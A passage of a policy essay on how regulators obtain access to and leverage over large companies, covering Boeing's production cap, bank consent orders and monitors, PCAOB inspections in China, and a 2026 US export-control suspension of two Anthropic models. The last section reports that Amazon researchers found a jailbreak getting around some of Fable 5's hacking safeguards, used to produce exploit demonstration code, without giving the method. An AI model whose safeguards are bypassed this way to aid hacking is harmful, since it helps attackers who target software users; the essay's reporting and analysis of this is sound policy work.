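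The FAA set no end date for the cap. It raised the limit on 737 MAX production to 42 a month in October 2025, and in May 2026 Boeing's chief executive announced that the company had passed the review it needed to go to 47, according to BoltFlight, an aviation news site. In July Boeing was still working to reach a steady 47 and planned to go to 52 next (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). It now hopes to reach that rate in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*).

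The cap had little effect on production. Boeing delivered about 265 of its 737 jets in 2024, or 22 a month, because it slowed the line to fix its quality problems and then lost almost two months to a strike. Production didn't get back up to 38 a month until May 2025. The FAA raised the limit five months later, so the cap held production back for five months at most.

If Boeing could have built 42 aircraft a month throughout those five months, the limit would have reduced its output by 20 aircraft. BoltFlight reports an estimate that 60 extra aircraft a year would bring in up to $5 billion, so 20 would bring in up to about $1.7 billion. Boeing would receive most of that money late rather than lose it, since it has years of orders waiting and its customers can't easily go elsewhere.

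Since then, Boeing has again struggled to build as many aircraft as the FAA allows. It delivered an average of 37 a month in the first four months of 2026, when the limit was 42. By September, a shortage of wings was delaying its attempt to stabilize production at 47 a month, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX at 47 a*. Deliveries are an imperfect measure of production because some aircraft are stored before customers take them, but these figures suggest that the FAA's limit isn't the only thing restricting Boeing's output.

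The cap may still have affected Boeing's behavior while output was below 38 a month. Before the accident, the company had planned to reach 50 by 2025 or 2026. Without the cap, managers might have sped up the line before fixing it, as they had been under pressure to do for years. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the accident, the FAA's audit and a change of chief executive also pushed Boeing to fix the line first.

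The FAA's control over each production increase more clearly gave Boeing a reason to keep helping its inspectors. The agency put more inspectors into the factories of Boeing and its main fuselage supplier, had them talk to more employees, and met Boeing's leaders every week to review measures of production quality. The FAA already had the legal right to inspect, but Boeing now had to produce convincing evidence of improvement before it could increase production. The same applies to Boeing's new production line in Everett, Washington. Johnsson and Ostrower reported in November 2026 that the line still had to complete an FAA audit before Boeing could deliver aircraft from it (*Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle as its 737 North Line comes to*).

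### How regulators negotiate orders with conditions

Each of the two bank caps was one article in a much longer consent order. A consent order begins with a threat of formal proceedings. Under section 1818(b), a federal bank regulator can serve a bank with charges, prove them at a hearing, and order the bank to stop breaking the law and repair the damage. The bank can appeal to a federal court. To avoid these proceedings, the regulator usually drafts an order and invites the bank's directors to sign it.

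Each side gives something up. TD neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings and avoided a public hearing about them. In return, it waived its right to challenge the order in court. The OCC got a binding order at once, with conditions it might not have won from a judge.

Banks have some influence over an order's wording but less over whether to accept it. Senior Wells Fargo executives flew to Washington to argue against the asset cap but failed, and all of the bank's directors then signed the order.

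The regulator can fine a bank for each day it violates a final order, including a consent order the bank has signed, and a willful violation is one of the grounds for putting the bank into receivership. A bank could therefore be closed for willfully violating even a modest demand in a consent order, such as a quarterly report. The bank would still doubt that a late report could lead to closure, but it could no longer dispute that the report was due.

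The NRC's equivalent is the confirmatory order. When the agency believes a reactor operator has broken NRC rules, it often offers mediation before deciding on a penalty. If the two sides agree, the NRC writes the operator's commitments into an order that has the same force as one imposed without the operator's consent. The operator waives its right to a hearing, and the NRC usually reduces or drops the fine.

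Outsiders have little say in these bargains. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), the attorney general of Massachusetts requested a hearing because he doubted that an NRC order about the Pilgrim nuclear plant went far enough. A federal appeals court let the NRC deny his request because a hearing could consider only whether to uphold the order, not whether to make it tougher. This makes it easier for companies to agree to orders, but it also prevents outsiders from objecting to a weak one before it takes effect.

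Regulators add monitors, audits and extra reports to these orders because they have just learned that they can't rely on the company's own account. The regulator may also have too few inspectors to check a large repair program, so the company pays outsiders to do it. Wells Fargo had to get the Federal Reserve's approval for its outside experts and the scope of their work, then hand over the results within 30 days. It also had to report progress every quarter and use its best efforts to make current and former employees available for interviews about individual wrongdoing.

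An expert who depends on the company for fees may be reluctant to criticize it. TD's order partly addresses this by requiring the consultant reviewing the bank's money-laundering controls to send the report to the OCC and the bank's directors at the same time, and by letting the OCC ask for the working papers behind it.

### Two orders that created access

FirstEnergy, the operator of Davis-Besse, kept a useful report from the NRC for months, even though the NRC's inspectors could go anywhere in the plant. To support an insurance claim over the corroded reactor lid, the company had hired a consulting firm, which concluded in late 2006 that the corrosion had developed much faster than the company had told the NRC. The inspectors didn't know the report existed, and the company's insurance lawyers weren't thinking about the NRC.

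The NRC demanded an explanation, and in August 2007 it issued a confirmatory order. FirstEnergy agreed to check whether technical reports prepared for commercial disputes contained anything the NRC needed to know, and to train staff outside its nuclear division to recognize such information. The order covered a part of the company that resident inspectors had no routine reason to visit. It still relied on FirstEnergy's employees to spot the right documents, so it protected better against carelessness than against deliberate concealment.

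TD's settlement with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, went further. It requires the bank to let in and pay for a monitor for four years, in addition to the Justice Department's three-year monitor (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). FinCEN enforces the Bank Secrecy Act but leaves most routine examinations to the bank regulators, so it has no permanent team of examiners inside large banks.

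The terms would suit an inspector of almost any company. TD must give FinCEN's monitor access to any documents, facilities and employees the monitor requests within the scope of the job. The bank may withhold something only if handing it over would breach legal privilege or another law. If the monitor isn't satisfied with the bank's explanation, the bank must, on request, tell FinCEN in writing what it is withholding and why. FinCEN settles any dispute over the monitor's work plan and receives the monitor's reports at the same time as the bank.

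These rules make partial obstruction easier to punish, because TD can't lawfully leave a gap and wait for someone to notice. FinCEN also has an unusually strong sanction. If it alone decides that TD has broken the settlement, it can reopen the case and use as evidence TD's admissions to FinCEN that it willfully broke the law. That threat is far more believable than revoking TD's charter, because FinCEN could carry it out without closing any branches.

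### A price of doing business?

Critics of bank regulation complain that large companies treat penalties as a business expense. Senator Elizabeth Warren has said this about fines and called for asset caps instead, but the same objection applies to orders and even to caps. Wells Fargo was under two consent orders from 2016 when the Federal Reserve imposed a third in 2018. Citigroup signed orders in 2020 to improve its risk controls, and in 2024 regulators fined it $136 million for making too little progress. TD's American profits have grown quickly under its asset cap. A large bank can hire consultants, file its quarterly reports and keep operating for years, while the executives responsible retire and shareholders bear the cost.

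The usual reply is that a cap, unlike a fine, has no fixed cost. TD knew how much it would pay when it agreed to $3.09 billion in penalties, while Wells Fargo had no idea how much its cap would cost. Wells Fargo also couldn't pay to end the loss, because it had to satisfy the Federal Reserve first. Bloomberg estimated that the bank's missed profits came to almost 12 times TD's penalties.

In October 2024, an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, whether the bank was under a secret asset cap. Her first answer was vague, and Citigroup's shares had fallen 5% by the time she denied it. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors now expect a cap to be expensive.

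Regulators have also tried to stop companies from treating orders as routine. In January 2023, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, said the agency would actively consider restricting the growth of banks that failed to fix known problems on time (quoted in American Banker, *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*). This policy works as an enforcement pyramid should, by threatening a harsher penalty when milder measures fail.

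The reply is convincing when a cap restricts a company, as Wells Fargo's did from 2020 onward. It is much weaker when a company can't reach its limit, as Boeing couldn't for most of the time, or can earn more without growing. A regulator could deal with this by lowering the limit in stages, as the OCC can with TD. For a cap to work, the company also has to believe that the regulator won't lift it for political reasons before the company has complied. Under Wells Fargo's order, Federal Reserve staff could have ended the cap themselves. Warren persuaded the chair, Jerome Powell, to promise publicly that the full board would vote first, which made it harder to lift the cap quietly.

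A regulator also needs a violation to settle before it can get access through a consent order. FinCEN could place a monitor inside TD because the bank faced prosecution, and the monitor will normally leave after four years. A regulator that wants permanent inspectors in a company with a clean record has no violation to settle, so it needs a statute or license condition that already provides for them.

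## Cases in which exclusion was threatened to obtain access

Regulators have occasionally threatened to shut large companies out of a market unless the companies allowed outside inspections. New York threatened a British bank this way in 2012, and the United States threatened more than 200 Chinese companies under a law passed in 2020. Inspectors gained access both times. Habib Bank's departure from New York, Italy's restriction of ChatGPT and Brazil's suspension of X are less direct tests because the authorities mainly wanted the companies to obey other rules, but they still show how companies respond when exclusion is a real possibility.

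### Standard Chartered, 2012

Standard Chartered is based in London but does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Its New York branch, which operates under a state license, mainly clears dollars, meaning it settles payments in US currency for clients around the world. In 2012 it cleared about $190 billion a day, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012). Without the branch, the bank would have had to pay a competitor to clear dollars for its clients, and some clients would probably have left.

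Benjamin Lawsky, who ran the department, issued the order on August 6. He accused the bank of hiding about 60,000 payments for Iranian clients, worth at least $250 billion, and of obstructing regulators. By his account, regulators asked in 2006 for 12 months of figures on the bank's Iranian payments. Bank staff found 2,626 payments worth more than $16 billion in two years of records, but gave the regulators only four days of data. The bank also persuaded its consultant, Deloitte, to leave a revealing class of payments out of a supposedly independent report. This partial obstruction worked, and in 2007 the regulators released the bank from an earlier enforcement agreement.

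Lawsky gave Standard Chartered nine days to show why he shouldn't revoke its license, and why he shouldn't suspend its dollar clearing while he decided. In the same order, he told the bank to accept and pay for an on-site monitor of his choosing, starting immediately.

Investors took the threat seriously. On August 7 the shares fell by as much as 25% in London before closing down 16.5%, which cut the bank's market value by $9.1 billion, Associated Press (2012) reported. Lawsky had announced the order shortly before the previous day's close, and City A.M.'s *INVESTORS DESERT STAN CHART STOCK* put the total loss since the announcement at 24%. One analyst told Associated Press that losing the license was a far greater concern than any fine. The $9.1 billion drop was about 27 times what the bank eventually paid New York, though it also reflected fear of other regulators' penalties.

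In public, the bank fought back. It said that only $14 million of the payments had broken the rules, and its chief executive called the threat to its license disproportionate. But it settled on August 14, eight days after the order and one day before the hearing. The terms appear in Lawsky (2012), in *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services, Regarding Standard Chartered*:

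- a penalty of $340 million
- a monitor for at least two years, reporting directly to the department
- the department's own examiners on site at the bank
- permanent staff in the New York branch to audit the money-laundering checks that the bank carried out abroad

The shares rose 4% the next day to 1,426.5p but were still 11% below their pre-order price of 1,601.5p, according to The Independent's *Standard Chartered stained by settlement*.

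Standard Chartered had other reasons to settle besides the threat to its license. Reuters' *Benjamin Lawsky played hardball with Standard Chartered Plc* describes heavy pressure from shareholders to settle rather than risk the license, but also the bank's fear that Lawsky would release more embarrassing emails. Settling also spared the bank a public hearing. The talks were largely about the size of the fine, and the bank accepted the monitor with little resistance, as the model of refusal predicts when giving access would hurt a company much less than losing its license. Analysts at Credit Suisse called revocation a "major tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very costly event, in a note quoted by Euromoney's *Standard Chartered's $340m mea culpa*. The bank may therefore have given way to a threat that few people expected Lawsky to carry out.

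The threat was believable because New York would have suffered little if Lawsky had revoked the license. Other banks there could clear dollars, and the disruption would have fallen mostly on clients in Asia and the Middle East and on shareholders in London. Lawsky also ran an agency that was less than a year old and still had to establish its reputation. When federal regulators asked him to drop his case and join a single settlement, he refused. He was much like the agent Schelling suggested putting in charge of a threat. But his independence could also hurt his department. A person close to the federal investigation told Reuters that other agencies would probably stop sharing tips with it.

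The Federal Reserve used a more ordinary sanction for similar conduct. That December it fined the bank $100 million, a significant part of it for giving examiners inadequate and incomplete answers (Federal Reserve (2012)). The fine was about 2% of the group's 2011 profit.

### What the monitor found, and missed

The access lasted much longer than two years. In 2014 the monitor discovered that the bank's system for detecting suspicious payments was missing many of them. Lawsky then carried out a small part of his original threat (New York State Department of Financial Services, *NYDFS Announces Standard Chartered Bank To Suspend Dollar Clearing For High-Risk Clients*, 2014). The New York branch had to stop clearing dollars for high-risk retail business clients in Hong Kong, and it couldn't open dollar accounts for new customers without the department's approval. Both restrictions would end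 when the detection system met a standard the monitor approved. The bank also paid $300 million and kept the monitor for another two years.

An order in 2016 extended the monitor's term again. The term ended on December 31, 2018, and a consultant chosen by the department took over the next day (Hamblin (2018), in *Monitoring for Standard Chartered ends in New York*). The threat had worked within eight days, and it kept a monitor in the bank for about six years.

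The bank's conduct improved more slowly. Between November 2008 and July 2014, it processed nearly 15,000 illegal payments for Iranian parties, worth more than $600 million, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019). Some of them went through well after the 2012 settlement. Customers had sent payment requests to the Dubai branch by fax or through online banking, sometimes from Iran, and blocking the faxes took less than a week once the bank decided to do so. The monitor had been assigned to assess money-laundering controls in New York. An inspector with a narrow task can miss serious violations elsewhere in the same company, even when a regulator as aggressive as Lawsky is behind the appointment. The 2019 order imposed another $180 million penalty, though it credited the bank with very substantial cooperation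 and major improvements since about 2014.

### Chinese auditors and the three-year clock

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Its inspectors read the work papers in which auditors record how they checked a company's accounts, and question the people who wrote them. The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade Chinese authorities refused to let it inspect audits of Chinese companies listed in the United States (Orrick (2022)). The authorities said the papers might contain state secrets. An auditor in Shanghai that handed over its files without permission would have broken Chinese law.

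The American audit board could already exclude a firm for refusing an inspection, by revoking its registration, but it never did this to the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks. In January 2014, an administrative judge at the SEC ordered a six-month ban on those affiliates for withholding work papers from the agency's investigators. They appealed, and a year later they settled, each paying $500,000 and promising to follow new procedures for supplying documents. The SEC got some papers, but the board still couldn't inspect the firms. A ban that took effect would have left many Chinese companies, and some American companies with large Chinese operations, looking for a new auditor.

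Congress took a different approach in December 2020, after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted to inventing about $300 million in sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act threatened the companies whose accounts the auditors checked:

1. Each year, the board determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting audit firms completely.
2. If so, the SEC identifies the listed companies that used those firms.
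3. After three consecutive years, the SEC must prohibit trading in those companies' shares in the United States.

The board made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, so the ban could have taken effect in 2024. It would have applied to more than 200 companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022). Most could do nothing about the refusal, because it came from their government. The threat depended on the Chinese government caring whether its companies could raise money in New York.

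China evidently did care about the threat of exclusion. In April 2022, the China Securities Regulatory Commission softened its position and began helping with document requests from three investigations that the PCAOB had opened in March. On August 26, the two sides signed an agreement on inspections. The PCAOB then tested the agreement, and its *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes the results in detail.

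More than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn inspecting KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They examined eight audits in all, deliberately chosen from the kinds China had previously kept from them, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. Chinese officials had no say in the choice and learned which firms were involved only after signing the agreement. The inspectors read thousands of pages without redactions, interviewed everyone they asked to, and took away large quantities of documents in two batches. China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, according to the South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms' audit records*.

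The inspections began about 21 months after the law passed. On December 15, 2022, the board withdrew its finding against China, which reset the countdown to exclusion. Two weeks later, Congress shortened that countdown from three years to two, so a new refusal would lead to exclusion sooner.

The board's later findings suggest that its access was real, although it had some reason to claim success anyway. Admitting failure would have moved the United States closer to a ban that would hurt American investors. The inspection reports, published in May 2023, identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. That November, the board fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million (Williams, 2023, *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*). Inspectors would probably have found less if they had seen only what China wanted to show them.

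Some Chinese companies left the New York Stock Exchange before the inspectors arrived. PetroChina, China Life and three other large state-owned companies announced their departure on August 12, 2022, two weeks before the agreement, citing low trading volumes and administrative costs. The timing suggests that their owner, the Chinese state, may also have preferred that American regulators not inspect future audits of those companies.

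The access has lasted four years. In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China and watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that this was the first such visit by a head of the board since the agreement, and that continued full access remained the key to cooperation. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) adds that Washington has been examining the agreement more closely.

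American politicians could weaken the arrangement by threatening exclusion for other reasons. In May 2025, two Republican committee chairmen asked the SEC to remove 25 Chinese companies from American exchanges over alleged links to China's military. China admits inspectors so that its companies can stay listed, and it would have little reason to continue if it expected the companies to be removed anyway.

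### Habib Bank, 2017

Standard Chartered could hardly do without New York, but Habib Bank, Pakistan's largest bank, decided to leave. It had run a branch there since 1978 and spent more than a decade under orders to improve its controls against money laundering. In August 2017, the New York State Department of Financial Services charged it with 53 violations and sought a fine of up to $630 million. Habib called the demand outrageous and said it would close the branch and give up its license.

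The department wanted the bank to repair its controls and pay a penalty for having failed to do so. It hadn't asked to revoke the license, but Habib concluded that the branch was no longer worth keeping. The two sides settled on September 7, about two weeks after the charges. Habib paid $225 million and agreed to leave.

New York kept some access for a while, because a bank needs the regulator's consent to surrender its license. The department made Habib close the branch in an orderly way and pay an outside consultant for a wider review of its past transactions. After that, New York's examiners had no branch to visit. Habib still needed dollars for its customers, so it had to use other banks. Those banks have records of the payments that pass through them, but not of what Habib knows about the people making them.

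For Habib, the cost of complying, c in the model, had come to exceed the value of the New York license. A small L has the same effect as a small q. A regulator that can exclude a company from only one market therefore can't demand more than that market is worth to the company. If the danger comes from what the company does elsewhere, its departure may make matters worse, because the activity continues and the regulator can no longer observe it.

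### ChatGPT in Italy and X in Brazil

Italy and Brazil wanted OpenAI and X to comply with national law, not to admit inspectors. Both countries restricted the companies' services rather than only threatening to.

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' personal data. It said that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for collecting the data used to train ChatGPT, told people too little about that use, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy the next day.

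On April 12 the authority set out its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added a notice explaining how it used personal data, a form for objecting to the use of that data in training, and an age check. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after four weeks. The changes were fairly inexpensive, and OpenAI stood to lose more than the Italian market, because the same privacy law applies throughout the European Union and other countries' authorities had begun asking questions too. The authority continued its investigation after the service returned, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI said it would appeal.

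The same authority was less successful with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. In January 2025 it asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, and the authority restricted its service as well. This case came closer to a dispute over access because it began with a refusal to answer questions. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek didn't return within weeks with a list of changes.

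Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered the social network X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused, and on August 17, 2024 it announced that it was closing its Brazilian office. Moraes gave it 24 hours to name a legal representative in the country. When it didn't, he suspended X in Brazil on August 30, and a panel of five judges unanimously upheld his decision three days later.

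X had more than 20 million users in Brazil, and many of them moved to rivals such as Bluesky and Threads. Its owner, Elon Musk, had called Moraes a dictator, but within a month X had blocked the accounts and named a representative. It then paid about $5 million in fines, and Moraes restored the service on October 8, after 39 days. X had not complied after explicit warnings, so the threat worked on this company only after the judge carried it out. He could do so without too much harm because the suspension was reversible and Brazilians could post elsewhere.

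X's legal representative was someone the court could serve with orders and hold responsible. An inspector also needs someone in the country who is required to respond, though having a representative is not itself a form of inspection.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An official with discretion over a sanction can act quickly and change the terms, but can also give in. Lawsky got a monitor in eight days, but a regulator more anxious to please the Treasury might have dropped the case even sooner. A company facing a discretionary threat has to judge whether the particular official will carry it out. Standard Chartered had little evidence for judging Lawsky, because his department had almost no record.

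The 2020 law left Chinese officials much less uncertain about what would trigger a trading ban and how to prevent it. The SEC would have to ban trading after the required number of findings, so lobbying it for leniency was pointless. The countdown to a ban would stop if China granted access, which the board defined by three tests. The board had to be able to choose which audits to inspect, see complete audit papers, and question anyone involved.

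The trigger wasn't fully automatic, because the board still had to decide whether its access was complete. If inspectors had seen 95% of the papers, the board might have been tempted to call its access complete, just as prosecutors chose charges that would spare banks a hearing on their charters. The three tests limited this temptation because a partial refusal counted as a refusal. CCH notes that the board repeats its determination every year, and the board can also reverse it sooner if China obstructs an inspection. China therefore has to keep cooperating, whereas Standard Chartered's monitor had a fixed term that the department could extend only with a new order.

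American regulators tried a discretionary sanction on Chinese auditors in 2014 and an automatic one from 2020, and only the automatic one led to inspections. This comparison favors automatic triggers, but not decisively, because two other things also changed. Congress moved the penalty from the auditors to their clients, whom the Chinese government cared about more, and relations between the two countries had worsened enough to make a ban believable.

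| Target | Importance to the public where the threat was made | Substitutes | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered | Low in New York, though high for clients abroad | Other banks that clear dollars | Discretionary | Monitor and examiners agreed in 8 days; monitor stayed until the end of 2018 |
| Chinese companies listed in the US | Moderate; many American investors held shares | Other investments, and Hong Kong listings for some companies | Automatic after repeated findings | Inspections after about 21 months; still continuing in October 2026 |
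| Habib Bank | Low | Other banks | Discretionary | Bank left after about two weeks of dispute and paid $225 million |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Low to moderate; the service was four months old | Other chatbots, mostly weaker | Discretionary | Privacy changes after 4 weeks; no inspectors |
| X in Brazil | High; more than 20 million users | Bluesky, Threads and others | Discretionary | Compliance after 39 days; no inspectors |

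### Foreign companies and one market

These five cases show that threatening a large company with exclusion can get inspectors in, and that the access can last for years after the crisis. They also suggest that companies give way quickly when the demand is easy to meet. Standard Chartered accepted a monitor and OpenAI added some notices and a form, but neither had to give up its main product. The cases don't show how often such threats succeed. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened, and threats that regulators quietly drop rarely make the news.

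In every case, the authority threatened a foreign company. New York could risk harming a British bank, and Brazil an American social network, because the shareholders and most of the employees lived elsewhere. Each company would also have kept its business in other countries if it had been excluded. These threats were therefore more credible than a threat by a company's own government to close it altogether.

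A government that acts against one of its own leading companies, as the United States did when it suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026, suffers far more of the harm itself. But it has one advantage that New York lacked in its dispute with Habib, because a company can close a foreign branch much more easily than it can move its headquarters, staff and data centers abroad.

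## The US suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic held no license that the government could suspend, so officials used export-control law to suddenly require one. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans. The department lifted the order 18 days later.

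### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer could ask whether an unreleased model counted as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities passed a classified threshold. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

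The order also stated that nothing in its section on these models authorized a mandatory license for releasing them. That clause limited only the order itself, so the Commerce Department kept whatever powers it already had over exports.

### From release to withdrawal

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to organizations in Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected companies and institutions use its most capable models to find flaws in software. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and nobody had objected.

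Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved 111 organizations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

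Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models.

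The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. In both accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued instead of agreeing. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

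### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said publicly that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Another official complained of the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

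Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

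The company later tested its claim. In one case described in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report.

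Anthropic has the better case on the technical question. It named the models that could do the same thing, and an outside expert agreed, although she had received the report from Anthropic. The complaint about the company's conduct is harder to dismiss. Anthropic produced a fix in less than three weeks, so it could have offered to pause Fable 5 while it worked on one. But a company with 90 minutes and no description of the threat can't easily judge whether a pause is worthwhile.

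The government may also have known more than it said. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, though Semafor couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

### A license requirement for one company

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company that it now needs a license for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or a comment period. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that these letters also don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications need (S&P Global (2026)).

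Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used these letters to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It required a license before the company gave the models to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times (2026).

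The letter left Anthropic free to offer the models to Americans. It covered foreigners in the United States because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The only exceptions were for lawful permanent residents and a few other groups. Some of Anthropic's researchers therefore needed a license to use the models they had helped build.

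A regulator can use this method much faster than it can suspend a license, because a company without a license has no right to the usual notice and chance to comply. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions for judicial review.

### Whether remote use is an export

Users of Fable 5 send requests over the internet and receive answers, while the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. The letter's legality depends largely on whether Anthropic exports something when it sends an answer to a foreigner.

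Previous practice suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't have the power to control remote use of software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau advised that remote use isn't an export if the user receives neither the underlying technology nor the source code. The House seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control remote use and would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

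The rule on deemed exports raises a similar difficulty, because it covers only a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sees neither the model's code nor its weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. The government could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities by asking it vast numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rule leaves out finished programs even though programmers can work backward from them to the source code.

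Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal framework "facially plausible". He suggested that the model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop or use cyberattack software. That would avoid the problem of release, since users receive the answers. But the letter, which became public the day after he wrote, imposed the requirement on the two models and didn't specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

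The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the case awkwardly. One concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, but he applied it to all foreigners. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked him whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice requirements of the law containing this second provision (Rep. Liccardo's office (2026)).

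Rozenshtein thought the government's legal case would be strongest if it controlled only the weights. Such an order would have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary customers, because the weights never leave the company's servers. The part of the letter that forced the withdrawal therefore had the weakest legal support.

Legion, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, before any judge had ruled. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Even a legally doubtful order can be a believable threat, because the prospect of winning in court offers little protection when the sanction takes effect the same evening and every day without the model costs money.

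### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Sacks wrote that the problem "should be easily resolved", but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which security experts say no AI company knows how to build. The four House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide. Philadelphia Electric had faced the same uncertainty when the NRC closed Peach Bottom without saying what the company had to do to reopen it.

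A more conciliatory round followed, in which Tom Brown, an Anthropic founder, met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). On June 26, Lutnick exempted an approved list of organizations and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to Mythos 5.

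Fable 5 remained restricted for the moment. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time.

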